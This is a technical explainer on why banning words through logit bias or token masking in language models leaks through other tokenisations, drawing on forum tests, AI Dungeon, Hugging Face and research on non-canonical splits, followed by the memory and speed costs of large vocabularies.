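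The drop in perplexity shows how much probability the filter redistributed. For the released model, the filter reduced perplexity by 10.9%, so tokens with an e together had an average probability of at most 10.9% per step. After training on the dataset, the model gave these tokens little probability, and the filter reduced perplexity by only 0.3% and 0.6%. Training reduced perplexity far more, from 237.37 to 78.24 after five epochs without any filter.

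Later work confirms that banning tokens can exclude a letter completely. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 to rewrite Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* as a lipogram, banning every token that contains an e. In the original, 37.5% of words contain an e, and in all three rewrites none do. However, a program that simply deleted every e from the novel also scored perfectly, so this measure does not show whether the text is readable.

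### How a banned word gets through

No single set of tokens bans a word exactly, so developers have to decide which tokens to mask. The word can still appear if they make the obvious choice and mask the token that spells it. AI.Dev, in *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a March 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, put the strongest penalty on token 2590, which spells "model", and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to introduce itself. The answer still contained "AI language model".

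Another participant instead penalised the two tokens for the phrase "language model", and the word "model" disappeared. This worked because the word has a leading space inside the phrase, so the penalty applied to " model" (token 1646), which the first ban had not covered. The participant mistakenly concluded that bans work better with longer phrases.

AI.Dev then ran a cleaner test with a joke about a tomato, always using the most probable token at each step:

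| Banned tokens | What the tomato turned |
|---|---|
| "red" | red |
| " red" | bright-red |
| " red" and "-red" | bright pink |

The second answer still contained "red" because GPT-3.5 Turbo's tokeniser has a separate token, "-red", that the ban on " red" did not cover. The third attempt succeeded for this joke, but capitalised forms such as " Red" were still allowed, and a different prompt might have produced one.

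A developer can find these variants by searching the vocabulary, provided that each one is a single token. When a variant consists of several tokens, no entry in the vocabulary matches it. In *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, another thread on the forum, a user wanted to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from writing "assume". The user had looked up the word's two token numbers and banned both, but without success. The numbers came from the tokeniser of the older GPT-3, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary they belonged to other strings. The ban therefore missed "assume" and penalised two unrelated tokens. A reply listed the correct numbers:

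| Form | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| " assume" | 9855 |
| "assume" | 46151 |
| " Assume" | 63297 |
| "Assume" | 5733, 3972 |
| "presume" | 24544, 3972 |

Three of the four forms of "assume" are single tokens, so banning them is simple. The capitalised form without a preceding space, as at the start of an answer, is two tokens, so a developer who wants to block it with a token ban has to mask at least one of them.

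### How other words get blocked

In the last line of the table, token 3972 is the second half of both "Assume" and "presume", so masking it to block "Assume" also removes the usual way to write "presume". OpenAI similarly warns in its help page for logit bias that biasing part of a word can affect other words with the same token.

The problem is often worse when a developer masks the first piece. Suppose that a tokeniser splits "catatonic" into " cat", "aton" and "ic". Masking " cat" prevents the model from writing "catatonic" in the usual way, along with "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. A frequent word such as "category" probably has its own token, so the mask would not affect it. Masking "ic" would instead affect other words that end in that token, and masking "aton" might affect "automaton". Masking the rarest piece usually does the least damage, but even that piece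 may appear in other words.

Over-blocking is therefore worst for the words that are hardest to ban. When a rare word splits into a few longish pieces, it is usually because those pieces are common elsewhere, so banning any of them affects those other uses too.

Banning a single-token word can cause over-blocking as well. In GPT-2, a ban on "mat" also blocks "matron", because both start with the token " mat". A tokeniser with an end-of-word marker would avoid this error.

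Each token added to the list makes the banned word less likely to appear, but may also block other words. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the rule. A company that faces legal trouble if the word appears even once may accept losing a few harmless words, while a novelist probably would not.

### AI Dungeon's list of banned words

Latitude, the company behind the text adventure AI Dungeon, made an early attempt to manage this trade-off. In the game, GPT-3 writes the story in response to the player's actions. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, written about six months after GPT-3's beta test began, explains how the company let players ban words from their stories.

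Latitude demonstrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. GPT-3 gave " Paris" a probability of 41% and the fragment " par" 13%. A bias of −1 on " Paris" reduced its odds to 37% of their original value. Its probability fell to 20%, while that of " par" rose to 18%, and GPT-3 still chose " Paris". A bias of −10 made " Paris" almost impossible, and GPT-3 answered " paris" in lower case. GPT-3's vocabulary has no single token for this form, so the model wrote it as " par" followed by "is". When Latitude penalised " par" too, the model produced neither form of the word and answered instead that France is a country.

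For each word on a player's list, AI Dungeon took two steps:

1. It searched the vocabulary for all tokens that spell the word, regardless of capitals and with or without a leading space, and gave each of them a bias of −100.
2. If a form of the word consisted of several tokens, it also lowered the probability of the first one.

Players wanted to ban "suddenly", among other words, because the game tended to use it just before killing their character. The search found three tokens: " suddenly", " Suddenly" and "Suddenly". The lower-case form without a leading space has no token of its own, so it fell under the second step.

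The search fixes the problem that AI.Dev found with "model" and "red", at least for capitals and spaces. It would still miss a token such as "-red", because it looks for exact matches. The second step blocks many multi-token forms but also blocks too much. The token " par" is also a complete word, so if a player bans "Paris", the model may be unable to use "par" in a story about golf. Latitude acknowledged that the method could block acceptable but rare words and was working on the trade-off.

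Long word lists were also difficult because OpenAI then accepted biases for at most 300 tokens per request. A word like "suddenly" needs three entries for the forms that are single tokens and at least one more for the remaining form, so about 75 such words would reach the limit.

### Which OpenAI models still accept logit bias

Developers can no longer count on logit bias in OpenAI's newest models. The company's help page describes the setting as available on supported models but does not list them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the interface that includes logit bias, warns that support for individual settings varies between models, especially newer reasoning models, which generate a hidden chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

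Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. Its documentation lists logit bias among the settings that reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.5 do not support, along with temperature and the option to view token probabilities.

For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and token probabilities from requests unless reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide does not mention logit bias, but Microsoft groups it with the other two settings, so it probably does not work on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. It may or may not work on the other three models with reasoning off.

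Older models that do not reason are the most likely to accept logit bias. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini accepted it in the 2024 forum tests, and both were still on OpenAI's list of model names in 2026, along with GPT-4.1. In another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that GPT-5's chat version accepted it too. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on August 10, 2026.

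A developer who needs a hard ban on a word in OpenAI's strongest models will therefore probably have to check the text after the model writes it. Developers who use open models run the software themselves, so they can change the logits as they like.

### Masking only the last token of a banned sequence

For open models, Hugging Face's library offers a more selective rule than AI Dungeon's. The developer supplies each banned word as a sequence of tokens. The software masks a single-token word at every step, but it masks the last token of a longer sequence only when the earlier tokens immediately precede it.

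To ban "matron" in GPT-2, the developer would supply the sequence " mat", "ron". The model can then still write either token, but it can't write "ron" directly after " mat". The word "mat" and all other words that contain either piece remain available, so the rule avoids most of the over-blocking caused by AI Dungeon's second step.

Filtering tokens blocks a word only if the developer lists every form of it. Hugging Face's documentation illustrates this with a small Qwen model that completes a sentence about Donald Trump's full name. A bias of −10 on "Trump" has no effect, because the model writes the name with a leading space. The same bias on " Trump" changes the answer to "Donald John Harper". In another example, GPT-2 describes a cake as "a bit of a mess", and a ban on " mess" changes this to "a bit of a surprise". The ban works because " mess" is a single token in the middle of a sentence,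 but it does not cover "Mess" at the beginning of a sentence.

The rule can also block words that were not banned, because it does not check whether the word has ended. If the banned word is "mat", its sequence is the single token " mat", so the rule also blocks "matron", just as an ordinary token ban does. The same happens with longer sequences whenever the tokeniser starts another word with the same tokens.

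A less visible problem is that the rule intervenes late, which can leave the model with the beginning of a word that it has no good way to finish. Suppose that after "I was a", the model gives " mat" a probability of 2%, and that after " mat" it gives "ron" 95%. (These figures are invented.) Without a ban, the model would write "matron" 1.9% of the time and continue " mat" in some other way 0.1% of the time. Under Hugging Face's rule, it still chooses " mat" 2% of the time, mostly because "matron" would have been a good continuation. Since "ron" is no longer possible, the other continuations become 20 times as frequent. If the software instead generated complete texts and discarded those with "matron", the other continuations would stay at about 0.1%.

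Hugging Face recommends two remedies for sequences of several tokens. One is beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps those with the highest overall probability. A continuation that gets stuck after " mat" would usually be dropped for a better one. The other is to bias the beginning of the sequence as well, so that the bias takes effect earlier. This is essentially AI Dungeon's second step, and it brings back the over-blocking that the rule was meant to avoid.

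vLLM's code for banned words is based on Hugging Face's, so it has the same weaknesses. Both programs compare token IDs rather than letters, and therefore miss a banned word if the model spells it with a different sequence of tokens.

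## Whether models write a banned word with other tokens

Roush and colleagues observed that language models "occasionally" build a word from subwords even when the vocabulary contains the whole word. They found this startling but did not report how often it happens.

They described the result as "functionally the same" continuation, which could cover several different things. If the software masks the token " time", the word can come back in three ways:

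| What comes back | Example | Whole-word search of the finished text for "time" |
|---|---|---|
| The same word in other tokens | " ti" + "me" | Finds it |
| A variant spelling | "Time", "t1me" | Finds it only if the search allows for that variant |
| Another form of the word | "times", "timing" | Misses it |

Only re-splitting, where the model writes the same characters with other tokens, results from tokenisation. Capitalised, misspelled and plural forms are different strings, so they would complicate a ban with any tokeniser.

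Most of the escapes that developers have reported are not clear cases of a model writing the banned string with other tokens. The lower-case " paris", the "-red" in "bright-red" and the Russian word for "online" all differ from the banned strings. Only the second "Hello World" answer may have been the same string split into different tokens.

### Answers to prompts

The most detailed counts come from a study of prices. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge per token, so a customer pays more if the model happens to spell the same text with more tokens. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, looked for such cases in seven models, with no words banned. The models translated, spell-checked or rephrased short Wikipedia texts. Each model answered 100 prompts for each task and language,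 100 times per prompt.

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German. Two of its answers had exactly the same text, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model had split "südöstlichen" (south-eastern) and "Brasilien" differently. With per-token pricing, the longer version would cost 7.7% more.

For the two open models, Chatzi and colleagues could see every token and compare it with the tokeniser's own split. The table gives the share of answers that were not canonical, first for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

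| Language of the answer | Translation from English | Spell-checking | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.5% / 8.6% | 0.2% / 0.7% |
| French | 3.5% / 8.6% | 11.8% / 18.4% | 2.2% / 3.7% |
| Portuguese | 3.9% / 10.0% | 11.9% / 16.8% | 2.2% / 3.0% |
| German | 6.1% / 17.6% | 10.4% / 19.0% | 5.7% / 4.9% |
| Swahili | 18.6% / 37.2% | 17.4% / 19.4% | 10.3% / 18.0% |
| Turkish | 27.6% / 44.4% | 26.8% / 33.4% | 17.0% / 17.0% |

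These rates are for whole answers, and a single unusual split makes an answer non-canonical, so the rate per word is much lower. In a 12-word text, such as the German sentence about the river, a rate of 6.1% per answer is about 0.5% per word.

English has the lowest rates in both tasks that include it, and Turkish and Swahili mostly have the highest. This fits how tokenisers split words in these languages. A Turkish word usually consists of several tokens, so the model has more opportunities to produce a token that the tokeniser would not have used.

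When the same two models solved school maths problems, 29.4% of Qwen's German answers were non-canonical but only 0.6% of its French ones. The task also matters. In English, spell-checking produced far more unusual splits than rephrasing did. For the spell-checking task, Chatzi and colleagues replaced about one lower-case letter in ten with a random one. A typo makes the tokeniser split a word into odd pieces, and the models may have reused some of those pieces in their corrections, although the researchers did not test this.

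The proprietary models are harder to assess because GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku return only the text and the number of tokens. Chatzi and colleagues therefore looked for identical answers with different token counts. In German, they found such answers in at least one task for every proprietary model except Gemini. Gemini also produced a few non-canonical answers, but fewer than 1%. In Turkish and Swahili, GPT-5 mini gave the same answer with different token counts for at least 7% of the prompts. That figure is not comparable with those in the table, because it counts prompts with at least one such pair among 100 answers. It also misses any re-split that leaves the number of tokens unchanged. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

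All the languages in the study use the Latin alphabet. Chatzi and colleagues say that in most other scripts a token often covers no more than one character, which leaves many texts with only one possible split.

A non-canonical split also tends to persist. Chatzi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate 100 longer Wikipedia texts into German and tracked the words it first wrote with a non-canonical split. In 88% of cases, the model used the same split each time the word recurred. It returned to the canonical split in 10% and mixed the two in 2%. In one translation, it kept using a non-canonical split of "Stabsoffiziere" (staff officers). This is probably because models tend to repeat what is already in the text, including how it is split. If the same holds under a ban, a model that has written a banned word once with other tokens will probably do so again.

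### Texts without a prompt

Vieira and colleagues studied models generating text without a prompt. Their results make it possible to calculate Z, the probability that a text sampled from a model is canonical throughout.

They compared each model with a corrected version that can only produce canonical texts. The correction removes all non-canonical sequences and divides the probabilities of the rest by Z, so that they add up to one again. Every canonical text therefore becomes 1/Z times as likely. Vieira and colleagues report the effect as a change in log-loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to a test text. Dividing the probabilities by Z lowers the log-loss by −log₂ Z bits, so

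Z = 2^−(log-loss of the original model − log-loss of the corrected model).

For the smallest GPT-2 model, the log-loss on newspaper text falls from 201.0 to 199.1 bits. The difference is 1.9 bits, and 2^−1.9 is about 0.27. The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Model | Difference on newspaper text (bits) | Difference on Wikipedia text (bits) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 1.9 | 27% |
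| GPT-2 medium | 2.0 | 1.9 | 25–27% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 1.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 54–57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 38% |

Z is a property of the model, not the test text, so the two columns should agree, and they do apart from rounding. Taken at face value, the figures mean that between 43% and 75% of the texts these models write contain at least one non-canonical split.

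The study's results on text length help to check this. Vieira and colleagues estimated Z for texts cut off at different lengths. For the Llama models, Z stopped falling after about 256 tokens, while for GPT-2 it kept falling. They cut GPT-2's texts off at 1,024 tokens because the model tends to produce rambling text, and they expect its true Z to be much lower. One would expect this pattern if every additional token carries a small risk.

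The second check is less reassuring. An appendix lists each model's 20 most frequent non-canonical pairs of neighbouring tokens and how often each occurs per text on average. If 43% of texts contain at least one such pair, as Z implies for Llama 3.2 3B, the average number of pairs per text must be at least 0.43. The 20 pairs listed for Llama 3.2 3B add up to only 0.021, and the sums for all six models lie between 0.014 and 0.023. The rest would have to come from rarer pairs. The rarest pair listed for Llama 3.2 3B occurs about once in 10,000 texts, so it would take about 4,000 more pairs of that frequency to make up the difference.

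That is possible with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, but errors in the test may also contribute. To save time, Vieira and colleagues judged each pair by the merge rules alone and ignored pre-tokenisation, so the test sometimes rejected pairs that the real tokeniser produces. Two separate line breaks in GPT-2, for example, are canonical before a letter but not at the end of a text. Vieira and colleagues added exceptions for the errors they found, but acknowledge that these let some non-canonical pairs through. Any canonical pair that the test still rejects makes Z too low. The values in the table are therefore rough estimates.

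Many of the listed pairs are irrelevant to banned words. The most frequent one for Llama 3.1 8B is two wide spaces of the kind used in Japanese text. Others are exactly what Roush and colleagues described. GPT-2 small wrote " normalized" as " normal" + "ized" about once in 1,700 texts, although the whole word is in its vocabulary. "Occasionally" is a fair description of such a rate. The lists also include " eat" + "en" and " Congress" + "man".

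Unusual formatting can make a non-canonical split more probable than the canonical one. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a short biography of the actor Robert Boulter, from a Wikipedia dataset that puts spaces before full stops and writes hyphens as "@-@". GPT-2 gave the canonical split only 2.7% of the probability across all splits of this passage, and three other splits were more likely. For the ordinary string "Hello, world", the canonical split was the most probable of hundreds.

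### Why the two sets of rates differ

Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. According to the calculation above, 38% of its free texts are fully canonical, compared with 99.8% of its English rephrasings.

Length explains part of the gap. Chatzi and colleagues proved that with BPE, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever token comes next, apart from some exceptions that involve spaces. (Software can therefore enforce canonical output by checking one token at a time.) A long text has more chances to go wrong and cannot recover. If each token independently carries a risk q, a text of n tokens is fully canonical with probability

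(1 − q)ⁿ.

But length alone does not explain the difference. The Wikipedia texts had between 30 and 300 characters, so a typical English answer has perhaps 50 tokens. If 99.8% of answers are canonical at that length, about 99% should still be canonical at 256 tokens. At the higher error rate from English spell-checking, about 75% would still be canonical.

The rest of the gap probably has several causes. A model that rephrases a short article can copy most of its words from the prompt, where they are split in the canonical way. A model that starts from nothing may produce program code, tables, rare names or text in another language, all of which appear in the lists of frequent errors. Chatzi and colleagues also used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, while Vieira and colleagues used the original model, trained only to continue text. Chatzi and colleagues also compared the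 answers with the tokeniser's real output, which avoided the errors in Vieira and colleagues' faster test.

The rates for prompted answers are the better guide to most applications, but they may still be too high because Chatzi and colleagues sampled from all possible tokens at a temperature of 1. Many developers lower the temperature or exclude improbable tokens, and non-canonical tokens are usually improbable.

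### How well models read non-canonical text

Once a model has written a word in unusual tokens, it has to continue from them. If it could not read such tokens, the text that follows could go wrong every time it split a word in an unusual way.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in English by re-splitting the questions of 20 benchmarks. In one version they split the text at random into smaller tokens than usual, and in another they split it into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test with six benchmarks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of their normal score the models lost on average:

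| Test | Model | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| English | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| English | OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| 27 languages | Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| 27 languages | Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| 27 languages | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |

These losses are fairly small, given that the models had hardly ever seen such splits in training. Unusual splits even help with some tasks. Llama 3.1 8B counted the letters in a string correctly 73.5% of the time with single characters as tokens and 66.5% of the time with normal tokens. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right instead of the left, the model's accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

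Llama 3.1 8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual test as in the English one. The benchmarks differ, so this comparison is only approximate, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found clear differences between languages in their own test. Losses were relatively small in English and larger in languages whose words the tokeniser normally breaks into many pieces. The losses largely remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input is not the main reason for them.

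Larger models lost somewhat less accuracy. On a multilingual question-answering benchmark, the loss was 14.6% for Qwen3 4B and 10.8% for Qwen3 14B. Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3 8B on English questions, each split in up to 30 different ways. This raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split questions and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal ones. They describe the training as an effective remedy, but the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%, so the model became better at the task without becoming noticeably less sensitive to the split.

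These experiments put the unusual splits in the prompt, but a word that evades a ban appears in the model's answer. This difference may matter, because Zheng and colleagues found that models without instruction training produced garbled text when a question was split into single characters. One replied with phrases such as "gauests at your hoome". Yet these models recognised the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B repeated a re-split word correctly 90.8% of the time, almost as often as the instruction-trained version (92.0%). Neither version could reliably distinguish a re-split word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both process the text as if it were full of typos. The base version imitates the typos, while the instruction-trained version has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

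This ability depended on a clear separation between question and answer. When Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model without the markers that separate the two, its answers to re-split questions became incoherent, so it is unclear how well a model handles unusual splits in its own answer. But re-splitting a single word disturbs a text much less than splitting all of it into single characters, and GPT-4o mini wrote readable German translations that contained several re-split words.

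Zheng and colleagues also observed that models answer in canonical tokens even when the question's tokens are not canonical, and they think a model is very unlikely to produce a non-canonical split by itself. Chatzi and colleagues' rephrasing results support this for English, but their Turkish and Swahili results show that it does not hold for every language.

### How a ban makes other splits more likely

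All these rates apply to models that can use the canonical token. A ban masks that token, and rescaling then multiplies the probability of every other token at that step by 1/(1 − p), where p is the banned token's probability before masking.

Suppose that a model can also write the banned word by starting with another token, and that this re-split has a total probability r of 0.01%. (The figure is invented.) After masking, its probability becomes r/(1 − p):

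| Probability of the banned token (p) | Multiplier | Probability of the re-split after masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.0125% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10% |

When a word's usual token is banned, the probability of a re-split depends on its share of the remaining probability. If the sentence can continue in many ways, synonyms and other phrasings take up most of the remainder, and the re-split stays rare. If the context practically dictates the banned word, as in a fixed phrase or a name, there are few alternatives, and a split that the model would otherwise almost never use can take a substantial share. In Llama's German translations, re-splits averaged 0.5% per word. If a word's usual token had a probability of 95% and its re-splits 0.5%, banning the token would raise the re-splits to 10%.

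The risk also accumulates over a text. If a banned word is the natural choice in 20 places and has a 1% chance of getting past the ban each time, it has an 18% chance of appearing at least once. After that, the tendency to repeat an earlier split would make it more likely to appear again.

This rescaling can account for the results of Latitude's test with the capital of France. A bias of −1 is weaker than a mask and multiplies the other tokens' probabilities by 1/(1 − p + p × exp(−1)), which is 1.35 for " Paris", whose initial probability p was 41%. The formula predicts 17.5% for " par" and 20.4% for " Paris", close to the 18% and 20% that Latitude measured. A complete mask would have raised " par" to 22%.

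Masking can lead a model to write a banned word with other tokens even if the model has no preference for evading the ban. The software changes the logits after the model has computed them, so at the step where the mask first takes effect, the model's own output is the same as it would have been without a ban. At later steps, the model's input is the prompt and the text generated so far, which contain no information about the ban unless the prompt mentions it.

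### Banned words in English–Czech translation

The closest thing to a measurement of evasion comes from machine translation. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied how well an English-to-Czech translation system can avoid given words. The system was much smaller than today's language models and could only translate.

In the main experiment, the system translated each sentence twice. Jon and colleagues compared the first translation with one by a human and banned every word that the human had not used. The system then translated the sentence again without those words. They tried three ways of enforcing the ban:

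- **Filtering:** During beam search, the system drops any candidate translation that completes a banned word.
- **Penalty:** The system lowers the score of the token that would complete a banned word.
- **Training:** The system receives the banned words along with the English sentence and has learned from examples to avoid them.

Jon and colleagues examined the training method most closely, on a standard set of news texts. They counted how many of the banned words returned in exactly the same form and how many returned in any form, using a program that reduces each word to its dictionary form:

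| Version of the system | Same form | Any form |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with full words | 9% | 34% |
| Trained with word stems | 22% | 39% |

When trained with full words, the system avoided 91% of the banned forms, but 25% of the words came back with a different ending. In a sentence about the rapper Mac Miller, four of the eight banned words returned in another form, such as "text" (lyric) for "texty" (lyrics). A fifth, "diskusi" (discussion), returned in the alternative spelling "diskuzi". Training with stems reduced the share of words returning with a different ending to 17%, but only because more words returned in their original form. The translations also matched the human ones less closely. The 25% and 17% figures are approximate because the program that finds dictionary forms sometimes makes mistakes.

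Nearly all of this is inflection, which would be a problem with any tokeniser. Jon and colleagues did find one case caused by tokenisation. The system had wrongly translated "entertainment" in "entertainment city" as "útvarového", and the ban covered the tokens " útvar" + "ového". In the second translation, the system put an opening quotation mark directly before the word. Because the word no longer followed a space, its tokens became "ú", "t", "var" and "ového". The ban did not cover this sequence, and the same wrong word appeared again.

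According to Jon and colleagues, the quotation mark changes how their tokeniser splits the word, so the new split may well be canonical. A rule that allows only canonical tokens would not have stopped the model from writing the banned word. The developer would have had to list the word's tokens for every position where it can occur, including after quotation marks, brackets and hyphens.

The filtering method is closer to a token ban. At its strictest setting, the system drops every candidate that contains a banned token sequence. Jon and colleagues tested this on 50 sentences, and 5% of the banned words still appeared in the translations. When they banned each piece of the words separately instead of the complete sequence, 3% still appeared. In a harder test, they banned nearly all the content words of the first translation. In that test, 9% of the banned words appeared with the sequence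 ban and 7% with the piece ban, and translation quality fell sharply.

These figures are an upper limit on re-splitting in this experiment, because they ignore capitalisation and so also count banned words that returned with a capital letter. Jon and colleagues do not say how many of the escapes were re-splits. Filtering also works differently from masking and random sampling, because the system looks for the most probable translation, and a re-split word appears only if it is part of the best remaining candidate.

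None of these studies measures how often a language model re-splits a word because its usual token is banned. Roush and colleagues give no count, Chatzi and colleagues and Vieira and colleagues banned no words, and Jon and colleagues did not separate re-splits from other ways around the ban. A researcher with an open model could easily measure this by masking every single-token form of a word, recording the token IDs during generation, and counting the finished texts in which the word still appears. The prompts would need to range from ones where the word is possible to ones where it is almost certain, because the rates expected from the arithmetic are very different for the two.

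## What a larger vocabulary costs in memory and compute

A tokeniser with a token for every English word would need a much larger vocabulary than GPT-2's 50,257 entries. Transformer-XL, a research model from 2019, used a vocabulary of 267,735 words. One that also covered rarer names and technical terms might have a million. The calculations here use these three sizes.

### What the model stores and computes

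A model with a vocabulary of V tokens keeps two tables, each with V rows and d columns, or V × d parameters. The input table holds a vector of d numbers for each token the model can read. The output table holds one for each token the model can write, and the model multiplies its internal state by every one of these output vectors to get the logits. Some models use one table for both purposes, which halves the storage.

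The input table takes little work to use, because the software looks up only one row per token, however many rows there are. The output layer takes much more. For each generated token, the chip has to read all V × d weights from memory and perform one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2Vd operations.

Training adds another cost. The model predicts the next token at every position of many texts at once, and standard software stores all the logits until it has computed the error. This takes

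positions × V × 4 bytes

if each logit takes four bytes. The table gives the costs for d = 4,096, a typical width for a model with seven billion parameters. The reading times assume a speed of 1,359 GB per second, which Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026), in *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, measured on an Nvidia A100, a chip for data centres.

| | V = 50,257 | V = 267,735 | V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
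| Parameters per table | 0.21 billion | 1.10 billion | 4.10 billion |
| Memory per table at 2 bytes per weight | 0.41 GB | 2.19 GB | 8.19 GB |
| Operations per generated token | 0.41 billion | 2.19 billion | 8.19 billion |
| Time to read the output layer once | 0.3 ms | 1.6 ms | 6.0 ms |
| Logits for 32,768 training positions | 6.6 GB | 35.1 GB | 131.1 GB |

All this memory and compute use is proportional to V, so it is about 20 times as large for a million words as for GPT-2's vocabulary. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory, so the logits for a million words would not fit on one chip, even without the model. Mittal and colleagues ran out of memory with a vocabulary of only 65,536. Their software gathered the logits for 32,768 positions on a single chip, where they took up 8.6 GB, and the training run crashed.

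Training also requires extra data for each parameter, such as running averages that determine the size of the next adjustment. In one of Mittal and colleagues' models, these data took about eight bytes per parameter. At that rate, a table for 267,735 words needs another 9 GB, and a table for a million words needs another 33 GB.

### Why large models can afford more tokens

A wider model has longer vectors in its vocabulary tables, but the rest of the model grows faster. Most of its other matrices have a number of entries proportional to d², and larger models usually have more layers too. The share of the vocabulary in the total therefore falls. The next table shows the share of a single vocabulary table, using the widths that Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, assumed for models of different sizes:

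| Other parameters | d | V = 50,257 | V = 267,735 | V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3,200 | 5.1% | 22.2% | 51.6% |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | 2.9% | 13.5% | 36.9% |
| 70 billion | 8,192 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 10.5% |
| 300 billion | 16,384 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.2% |

In a small model, a table for a million words would have more parameters than everything else combined. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the table's overhead negligible for models with more than 100 billion parameters. That is fair for the vocabularies it compares, which have at most a few hundred thousand tokens, but a table for a million words would still make up 9% of a model with 130 billion other parameters.

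Some papers overstate how much memory and compute a larger vocabulary needs. GPT-3's output layer has about 618 million parameters, only about 0.35% of the model's 175 billion, and needs 1.23 billion operations per token. *CSV-Decode* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3 as its example, yet describes the output layer as the dominant bottleneck in generating text.

The share can also understate the output layer's effect on speed. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token but still use every row of the output layer. For speed, the output layer should be compared with the parameters such a model uses per token, not with the total.

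### What shorter sequences save

A larger vocabulary also has a benefit. If tokens are longer on average, the model needs fewer steps to write the same text, and every step it saves is a pass through the entire model. The time per character is

time per character = time per token / characters per token.

A larger vocabulary is therefore faster only if characters per token grow by a larger factor than time per token. Shorter sequences also reduce the memory the model needs for text it has already processed.

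The reduction in token count soon levels off as the vocabulary grows. Mittal and colleagues trained BPE tokenisers of eight sizes on English web text. The average token had 4.00 characters with a vocabulary of 8,192 and 5.19 with one of 262,144. Doubling the vocabulary to 524,288 lengthened the average token by only 0.6%, and doubling it again to 1,048,576 added another 0.3%.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, trained BPE tokenisers on several languages. They report the number of bits that an untrained model, which considers all tokens equally likely, would need per byte of text. Dividing log₂ V by this figure gives the average number of bytes per token:

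| Language | Smaller vocabulary | Bytes per token | Larger vocabulary | Bytes per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 4.5 | 1,048,576 | 5.1 | 13% |
| Russian | 117,360 | 9.2 | 1,048,576 | 10.2 | 10% |
| Hindi | 504 | 3.5 | 262,144 | 4.0 | 14% |

For English, a vocabulary 43 times as large produces tokens that are only 13% longer. Ordinary BPE tokens cannot cross a space, so word length limits token length. Most words in a text are common and already have their own tokens, and adding a rare word to the vocabulary helps only when that word occurs.

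The Hindi figures are low because Schaeffer and Koyejo used GPT-2's search pattern, which cuts Hindi words at vowel signs, as it does in Nepali. Since each character in Hindi's script takes three bytes, even the large vocabulary averages only 1.3 characters per token.

Tokens that cross spaces keep getting longer as the vocabulary grows. Schaeffer and Koyejo's results imply that SuperBPE with a vocabulary of about a million tokens averages about nine bytes per token in English. But this part of the saving doesn't help someone who wants one token per word.

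These figures allow a rough estimate of when a larger vocabulary pays. If the time per token is proportional to the number of weights the chip has to read, replacing GPT-2's vocabulary with a larger one increases it as follows:

| Other parameters | V = 267,735 | V = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | +22% | +96% |
| 7 billion | +12% | +54% |
| 70 billion | +2.5% | +11% |
| 300 billion | +1.2% | +5% |

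The average English token would have to become longer by at least the same percentage. The 13% gain in the previous table is measured from a smaller vocabulary than GPT-2's, so the gain from enlarging GPT-2's vocabulary would be less than 13%. A model with seven billion parameters would almost certainly write more slowly with either of the larger vocabularies. A model with 70 billion would probably benefit from 267,735 tokens but hardly from a million. A model with 300 billion might be slightly faster even with a million tokens.

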